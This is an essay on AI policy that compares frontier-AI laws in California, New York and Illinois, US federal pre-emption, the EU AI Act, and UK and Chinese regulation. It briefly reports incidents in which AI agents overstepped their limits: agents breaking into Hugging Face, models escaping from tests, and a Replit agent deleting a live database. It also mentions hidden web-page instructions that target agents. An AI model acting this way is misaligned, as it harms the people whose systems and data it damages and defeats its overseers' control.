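| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of mass harm | No ban |
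| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator, though the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

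Both bills protect whistleblowers. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't fit these differences well. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that SB 1047 applied stringent standards based on a model's size, without adequately considering whether people used it in high-risk settings. SB 53 dropped most of the stringent standards but kept the size threshold, so it didn't fix the fault he had named. Vetoing the first bill and signing the second was still consistent, because a rough threshold does less harm when it triggers only paperwork.

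SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's would have been. If training a model takes $500 million worth of computing power, a first violation under SB 1047 could have brought a $50 million fine. Under SB 53 the fine is at most $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. A fine that small works mainly through embarrassment, much like a voluntary policy, although a company that broke the law several times could face several fines.

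The vetoed bill would also have been more likely than SB 53 to cover the break-ins of 2026. It defined incidents to include a model doing things nobody had asked for, or a serious failure of controls, if either clearly raised the risk of mass harm.

Stanford Law School rates SB 53 on ten principles and finds that it fully meets none of them. It rates the law partial on security, transparency and cooperation, vague on five others, and finds nothing on data stewardship or explainability. The school's main criticism is that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but doesn't require anyone to verify that the companies can carry them out. This is a fair criticism of a law meant to prevent catastrophes. Some of the other low ratings matter less, because SB 53 was never meant to settle who owns training data.

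SB 53 can make backsliding by AI developers more visible, but it can't prevent it. An early test came less than two months after the law took effect, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law lets a developer weaken its published framework if it posts the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic in any case keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

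Little else about its record is public so far. Companies report incidents to the state in confidence, and the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) promised that the Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, with the first due in 2027. These recommendations give the state a regular chance to take a second step, although the legislature can ignore them.

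Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favorable in *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also warn that early choices about how to apply the law, such as how much detail a framework needs, will shape it for years. If California accepts vague frameworks in the first year, companies will have a reason to resist when it asks for more detail.

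Two of the contributors, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write the 2025 California report that recommended this approach, so they were assessing their own idea. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves are slight evidence that a first law builds skill, and that companies hire many of the people who gain it.

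### New York and Illinois

SB 53 can't have displaced the stronger SB 1047, because California's governor had already vetoed that bill. New York is a better test of whether a weak law displaces a strong one.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, a weaker California bill that had become law less than three months earlier. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

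New York still went further than California in some respects. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and is setting up an office to oversee those developers. The change from the first RAISE Act to the second fits the pessimistic prediction, but New York's additions to what California requires fit the optimistic one.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither of the two earlier state laws included this requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going significantly further than those laws.

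| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

(The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).)

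This sequence is the strongest evidence for the optimistic prediction. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, though two years earlier OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also included annual audits. Companies had become used to writing safety frameworks, so hiring auditors to check compliance with them was a smaller step than in 2024.

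The audits in Illinois will start two years later than they would have under SB 1047, though, which set a start date of January 2026. Many practices also have to exist before a legislature will require them. Karnofsky found in policy discussions that officials care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, state laws will mostly follow voluntary practice, and legislators will have trouble requiring practices that companies have dropped or never started. No company in the industry has ever paused because it reached a threshold, and none of the three state laws requires a pause.

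### A law that makes nobody hire an auditor

California returned to audits in September 2026 with SB 813. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature removed the commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an existing agency has until January 2028 to decide what criteria auditors must meet for the state to designate them as independent verification organizations. A designated auditor can charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

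The law states that no developer has to hire an auditor. If a victim sues, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting audits for compliance with state law.

California is preparing a supply of auditors but creating little demand for them. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors before there is an established supply, on the same day that California's criteria are due and a year before the registry has to open. Nobody designed the two laws to work together, but they might do so well if the auditors who qualify in California also do the audits in Illinois.

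The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported the laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory requirements based on what models can do. Both responses raise the question of whether Congress should replace the state laws.

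### Pre-emption

Pre-emption is the most direct way for a weak step to block a stronger one. If Congress passes modest rules and forbids states to go further, the modest rules become the limit.

The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would have turned the three states' frontier laws into federal ones. It would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Brad Carson of ARI, the group behind the September letter to the Senate, complained that the draft turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling.

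In several ways the draft was stronger than the laws it would have replaced. It required two audits a year, while Illinois requires one, and it allowed penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, presented the draft as turning the best state rules into national standards.

A simple comparison helps to separate the issues. Let s be the strength of the state rules and f the strength of the federal rules that would replace them. (Nobody can really measure this on one scale.) Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). If state rules protected only people in those states, the average protection for the country would be 0.4s, and a federal law would be an improvement if

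f > 0.4s

But a developer normally trains and tests one model for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. If so, people everywhere have protection of about s, and the federal law helps only if f > s.

The states might also have gone further if Congress had left them alone. Suppose they would have strengthened their rules steadily, by r a year. Their average strength over the three years of pre-emption would have been s + 1.5r, so the condition becomes

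f > s + 1.5r

If s is 10 and r is 2, a federal law with a strength of 12 is stronger than the state laws on the day it passes but does worse over the three years. The faster states are improving their laws, the more improvement a freeze prevents. In the ten months before the draft, California and New York had both passed frontier laws, and Illinois had just sent a third to its governor or was about to, so r was not small.

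The federal regulator's powers would also have ended after three years. If Congress had done nothing, the states would have regained their authority, and the country would have lost the federal rules it had accepted in exchange. That is better than permanent pre-emption, but it is a strange basis for stronger controls.

Weak state laws may also have helped to produce the federal proposals. LawAI reports that Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that pre-empted state laws, and that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model's cyber capabilities motivated Trahan to agree. OpenAI's June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, would have copied the three states' laws into federal law and likewise pre-empted the states. Companies wanted one set of rules instead of several, and Congress could ask for binding duties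 in return. If no state had passed a frontier law, supporters of regulation would have had much less to trade.

The bargain was risky for the same reason. In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier rules. They narrowed the pre-emption, but the bill would still have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill also left out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees who reported a danger through the new federal channel would not have had the draft's protection against losing their jobs for it.

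By December the three main bills in Congress all left stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The state laws had given Congress something to build on, and advocates of regulation had spent the summer arguing to keep them. But in their September letter, ARI and its allies also cited the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, so the state laws don't fully explain the shift.

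### Which controls get stronger

Anthropic weakened its promise when keeping it became burdensome, while no state has so far repealed or weakened its frontier law. This contrast between company policy and law does not hold for every control, however. The revision that ended Anthropic's promise to pause also expanded its public reporting. Reporting duties spread among the states, but proposed bans on dangerous releases did not make it into law.

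The kind of control seems to matter more. The optimistic prediction has done well on controls that produce information. Duties to publish, report and hire an auditor have mostly accumulated, in company policy as well as in law. The prediction has done badly on powers to stop a model or delay its release. Most of these have been lost, including Anthropic's promise to pause and the bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

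AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. Such laws pass, sometimes unanimously, because many people who disagree about what should come next can accept this starting point. A unanimous vote for an audit is therefore weak evidence of how many legislators would vote to block a release.

The pattern arises partly because some controls burden companies more than others. A report takes staff time, whereas a pause could leave a company behind its rivals, and a company that pauses alone takes that risk without stopping them. A law can solve that second problem by binding every developer at once. This is a good reason to expect more from legislation than from promises, and it follows directly from Anthropic's explanation for giving up its promise.

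Patashnik's point about who has a stake explains more of it. Auditors will earn a living from the Illinois law and can be expected to defend it. Anthropic's promise to pause gave nobody an income, and the people who wanted it kept were mostly outside the company and had no vote on the revision. A legislature could help a power to stop models last by giving someone a clear interest in it, for example by letting people harmed by a model sue a developer that released it against the regulator's orders.

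A legislature could also write the second step into the first law. Illinois did this on a small scale by passing its audit requirement 18 months before the audits begin. The audits need no further vote to start, so developers and trade groups that want to prevent them have to win one.

The December bills would let the government block dangerous models, so they are the next test of whether first steps lead to stronger ones. If one passes, the sequence from disclosure in California to audits in Illinois to a federal power to stop a release will look much like the history of drug regulation. It would have taken about a year and a half from the signing of SB 53, while Congress took decades to go from regulating drug labels to requiring approval.

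## Whether a complete framework can be written in time

Congress has yet to pass any of the three December bills, but the European Union has already enacted its AI Act, the fullest attempt so far at a complete framework. The Act puts bans, duties, regulators and fines into a single law.

### Seven years from the proposal to the last duty

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. General-purpose models don't have one intended use, and the draft had no rules for them.

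Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe how those rules got into the act. The member states' negotiators first added an article that excluded general-purpose AI as such. During 2022 they instead proposed some duties for systems that people might use for a high-risk purpose, and later the full set of high-risk duties. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the member states adopted their position unanimously in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament's version followed in June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call it the first draft to take full account of the new models.

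The new rules for general-purpose models nearly kept the law from passing. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, opposed binding duties for these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after 36 hours of talks. The deal gave general-purpose models their own set of rules, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes as a parallel track to the risk categories.

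| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | Commission proposes the act |
| December 8, 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2, 2026) |
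| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally August 2, 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The original act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as allowing effective human oversight, and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards bodies. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives both as reasons for the delay. Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would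 have begun.

This is a problem for the core-rules-first view. For high-risk systems, the EU had done roughly what that view recommends, fixing the duties in law and leaving the technical rules for later. It had also set a deadline similar to the American hazardous waste one, with the duties due to start in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. Legislators postponed that date as it approached. A deadline puts pressure on standards bodies and regulators only if they believe the legislature will let it take effect.

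Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission had proposed tying the new dates to when the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which restores some of the pressure, although the deadline has already moved once.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the rules that legislators added last are in force, while most of the Commission's original rules are not. One reason is that different groups wrote the details. Independent experts, working with companies and other groups, finished the code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months. Standards bodies had been working on the standards for high-risk systems since 2023, but in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (May 2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati reported that those standards had slipped to the end of 2026.

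### What the act covered and what it missed

The act fills several gaps that separate controls left. American state laws on frontier AI cover a few large developers, but the EU act also covers employers, schools and public agencies that use AI for listed purposes. It applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. It generally treats a language model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a thousandth of California's threshold, though the act's heaviest duties for models start at 10²⁵. The act also divides responsibility among the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organization that uses the system.

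Slow drafting helped the EU address general-purpose AI. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a year, it would have had an AI law before ChatGPT appeared, but the law would not have covered the models that soon mattered most. The member states were already arguing about general-purpose AI in 2021, but they did not yet know what the models could do, and at first they chose to leave them out of the law.

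AI agents arrived too late for even a slow legislature to take them into account. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the act assumes a system has clear limits when it goes on the market, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and everyone's role is easy to identify. The paper's main example is a vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but when the Wall Street Journal tried it in its own building, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and bought live fish. An assessment made at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

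The act applies to agents in principle, but its details often don't fit them:

- An agent counts as high-risk only if someone intends it for a listed use or as a safety component. Writing code isn't on the list, so the duty to build in logging would probably not have covered the Replit agent that deleted a live database.
- The makers of high-risk systems must guard against named attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. The list doesn't name hidden instructions on a web page, which are a more typical danger for agents.
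- People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it. This does little good if the agent has already sent the money.
- The code of practice recognizes that harm can come from several agents interacting, but gives developers no guidance on what to do about it.

The last of these is the kind of accident that Leveson's method is designed to find, and even a law covering the whole industry did not make anyone responsible for it.

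The Commission's first serious test is also about agents. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In June the US government had to use export-control law to stop a model, whereas the Commission now has powers written for the purpose. It may still not be able to use them in this case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the act, which exempts research, covers models that escape from a test. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could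 open formal investigations that month.

The Commission also needs enough staff to use its powers. Its AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The office has asked for 38 more staff, but they depend on the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

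The Omnibus is better evidence for the framework-first view in that it shows a complete framework can be revised fairly fast. The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original act. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. While the Omnibus was going through Parliament, legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce such images, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

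The timing was lucky because a suitable bill was already going through the legislature. The same bill weakened other parts of the act. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support that knowledge. But the result shows that a legislature can sometimes add a prohibition, as well as another reporting duty, when the victims are easy to see.

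### Britain's principles

The United Kingdom has tried to regulate AI without a general AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, within the laws they already enforced. For example, a medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine, and a financial regulator with AI in banking.

Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, defended this approach against the EU's. Gikay argued that the EU had taken its fixed categories largely from product-safety law, to stay consistent with existing rules on goods such as toys and lifts. In Gikay's view, the act regulates some uses too heavily and others too lightly because these categories ignore much of the context. Gikay recommended that British regulators instead judge each use in its setting, look at how often the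 feared harm occurs, and adjust.

The criticism of the EU has held up well. A simple tool that ranks job applicants can fall under the act's heaviest duties, while a coding agent with access to a company's live records may fall under hardly any. The case for the British alternative looks weaker than it did in 2024. In the white paper, the government expected that regulators might later get a legal duty to take account of the principles. A private member's bill to create an AI authority that would coordinate the regulators lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. That July, the new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

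Britain took useful steps in the meantime. It set up AISI in 2023, and by 2026 the institute was one of the most important testers of frontier models. In early 2026, after the Grok scandal and months before the EU's ban, ministers brought into force an offense of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. That offense applies to the person who makes the image, whereas the EU's ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool.

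Gikay's argument thus has the weakness Bendor found in Lindblom's, since it argues against comprehensive planning more convincingly than it argues for incrementalism. An incremental policy can adapt easily, but somebody still has to take the next step, and the British government kept putting off that step for frontier developers.

### China's registry

China's government has taken more of those steps. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos, news or products a person sees. The draft came out in August 2021, four months after the EU's proposal, and the final rule took effect in March 2022. It let users turn off personalized recommendations and banned companies from using the algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

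The rule also created an algorithm registry. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people had to file details of its algorithm, along with its own assessment of the risks, within ten working days of starting the service.

A second rule, on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media), applied from January 2023. It required labels on content that might mislead people, and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edited. The authorities issued it five days before ChatGPT came out. It covered generated text but did not deal fully with chatbots trained on much of the internet, so the regulator published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023. The final version applied from August.

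Both later rules required companies to file with the registry that the first had created. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in "China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made" (2023), argues that such reusable tools make each new rule easier to write, and that officials gain expertise with each one. This is close to what the controls-first view predicts. China has since taken more steps, including labeling rules in 2025. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that builds on the generative AI rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes June 2026* (2026). That month, Gardhouse and Oueslati were still asking the EU for guidance on agents.

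The three approaches compare as follows:

| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2021 | March 2023 | August 2021 |
| From proposal to first binding duty | 3 years 9 months | The white paper created none | 6 months |
| From ChatGPT's release to duties aimed at such models | 2 years 8 months, and another year before enforcement | None by the start of 2026 | 8½ months |
| Coverage | Listed uses in many sectors, plus general-purpose models | Whatever existing regulators already cover | Recommendation, synthetic media and generative AI offered to the public |
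| Changes so far | One major amendment | New bodies and offenses, but no general AI law | Two more rules within 18 months of the first, then labeling rules and the policy on agents |

China moves quickly partly because its political system lets regulators issue rules without a vote in parliament or much risk that a court will strike them down. The rules also serve censorship. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values," and the registry helps the state monitor anything that can influence the public. A democratic government could not match China's pace without copying parts of this system that it would not want.

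The Chinese case also supports the controls-first view less strongly than the sequence of rules suggests, because China settled enforcement powers before it added technical rules. The Cyberspace Administration had existed for years before the first algorithm rule, and laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information had already given it and other agencies powers to inspect and punish companies. It could write a rule on generative AI in four months because nobody had to decide who would enforce it.

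Separate rules also left a familiar gap. The generative AI rule exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so it doesn't cover a developer's internal models. The government planned to cover the rest with a comprehensive AI law, which was on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025.

### A year-long policy inside one company

A company doesn't need a parliamentary majority to set rules for its own staff, so it should be able to write a full set quickly. In *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet studied a global financial firm that tried, which they call FinCo to protect its identity. They interviewed 17 of its leaders in 2025.

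After ChatGPT appeared, FinCo's employees began using chatbots to draft messages to clients and summarize reports, without permission. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy. Hundreds of people contributed to it over close to a year, and it was out of date when they finished. The firm also set up regional committees that met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee that met quarterly to review high-risk ones. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

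The firm had also built a safe internal chatbot, which blocked outbound internet traffic, masked personal information and logged every conversation. Staff needed approval from the lawyers and a committee to use it. Many gave up and went back to unauthorized tools, which spread more widely than before. This is the displacement that worried Paz, and it left the firm's records less complete, because the safe chatbot would have logged those conversations.

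FinCo's experience, however, only weakly supports adding controls one at a time. Van der Meulen and colleagues thought the firm's short list of principles was sound. They blamed the slow policy cycle and the fixed committee schedule, and also found that the risk, compliance, legal and procurement teams had each developed their own criteria without coordinating. They advise keeping controls to the minimum that manages the risk, but designing them to work together. This advice is closer to a thin core with adjustable details than to either of the other views.

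One firm's experience is hard to generalize far. The interviews were with leaders, who notice stalled projects more easily than leaks that never happened, and the briefing gives no count of incidents before or after the policy. Large companies, many of them banks and insurers, fund MIT's center and have an interest in lighter internal rules. FinCo also used AI but did not develop it, while a frontier developer's mistakes can harm people who never dealt with the company. The timing probably does carry over, though. If a single company with a worried board needed a year to agree on rules for its own staff, a legislature is unlikely to need less for a whole industry.

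### How much time there is

Whether a year, or five, is too long depends on how soon AI becomes much more dangerous. Forecasters' estimates of this differ by about two decades.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

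In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about a similar milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. Different wording can't explain the gap between this panel and the smaller group, because the smaller group's milestone, beating top experts at nearly everything, sounds harder.

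Neither forecast deserves full confidence. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and its dates move a lot. Before this update, even its most bullish author gave only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029, and in late 2025 the group had moved its dates later by a few years. The institute's panels have tended to forecast too late. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025. This suggests that 2047 is too late, but not that 2027 is right.

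The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published the draft a month before the end of the current Congress, so they will have to introduce it in the next one. If Congress passed it by the middle of 2027, which would be remarkably fast, most of its measures would take effect around the beginning of 2029, after an 18-month delay. On the AI Futures Project's dates, AI would have become able to replace the best AI researchers at least a year earlier. If the panel's dates are right instead, the law would have nearly two decades to work, and Congress could revise it many times.

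Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against slow drafting. But building one control at a time also takes time, which its supporters often leave out. Someone has to run a control, notice what it missed, work out why, and change it. California took a year to go from a veto to a law, Anthropic took a year to revise its policy, and the Omnibus took eight months. Companies and laboratories can be quicker when they control the whole process themselves. For example, AISI fixed its test environments and resumed most of its evaluations within about two months.

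Suppose that a law like the SAFE AI Act takes two years from draft to duty, and that one at the EU's pace takes five years and three months, the time from the Commission's proposal to its power to enforce the rules on models. Suppose also that legislatures can manage one small step a year and companies one every two months. Then the time left allows roughly this:

| Time until the milestone | SAFE-style law in force beforehand | EU-paced law in force beforehand | Small legal steps | Small company steps |
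|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Not at all | Not at all | 1 | 6 |
| 3 years | 1 year | Not at all | 3 | 18 |
| 20 years | 18 years | Almost 15 years | 20 | 120 |

With one year left, the controls-first view does better in the table, but six company steps is close to the best case. Completing six would require people to notice failures promptly, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in of January 2026. The lessons also have to stay true, but a company that spends two months learning how one model behaves may then have to apply the lesson to a model that behaves differently. This problem would get worse if AI took over much of AI research and sped it up. The steps also don't help with irreversible harms.

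Congress could avoid some of the delay by letting inspections and emergency orders begin on the day the president signs the law, and keeping the 18 months for standards that take time to write. The EU staggered its dates in this way, although it put enforcement for general-purpose models near the end. Governments could also try to gain time by slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. The SAFE draft's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would give both routes more time if it worked, but not in 2027 if it takes effect in 2029.

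The dispute over whether to start with a framework or single controls matters most if the milestone is roughly three to eight years away. In that range, a government that drafts at the EU's pace might get less than three years of protection from its law, or none, while one that quickly passes a short law would get one to six years. If the milestone is 20 years away, legislators could start with either and still have time to add the other. If it is one year away, no new framework is likely to apply in time, and protection will come mostly from existing powers and controls.
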